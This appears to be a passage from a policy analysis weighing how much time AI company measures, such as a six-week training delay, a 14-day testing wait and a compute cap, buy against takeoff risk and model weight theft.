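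Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and none of these measures comes close to providing that. For comparison, Larsen and Dean (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power companies devote to capabilities research would provide about a year if it began in January 2027. They also work at the AI Futures Project, so all these figures come from one group's view of how takeoff would happen. The group has argued publicly for a much larger slowdown, and nobody can yet check its model against a real takeoff.

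Two to three days is the right estimate to use for how much time the training delay gives the rest of the world, but it understates the benefit to Anthropic's own security. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that Anthropic hasn't trained, so postponing the training by six weeks gives the security team about six more weeks to prepare for that theft. But six weeks would cover an overrun of only about 12% on a 12-month project. If the project took twice as long as planned, Anthropic would have to postpone the training by a year. The extra staff might shorten the project, but not if the work has to happen in stages or if the experienced people spend their time training the new ones.

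The 14-day wait is similarly useful only for tests that are ready to run. Tests expected to take ten days could overrun by 40% and still finish within the wait. If Anthropic still had to design the tests, the wait would probably end before it had any results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related criticism of earlier slowdowns by AI companies. He told Fortune (2026) in September that companies needed to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place, and that these still seemed to be missing.
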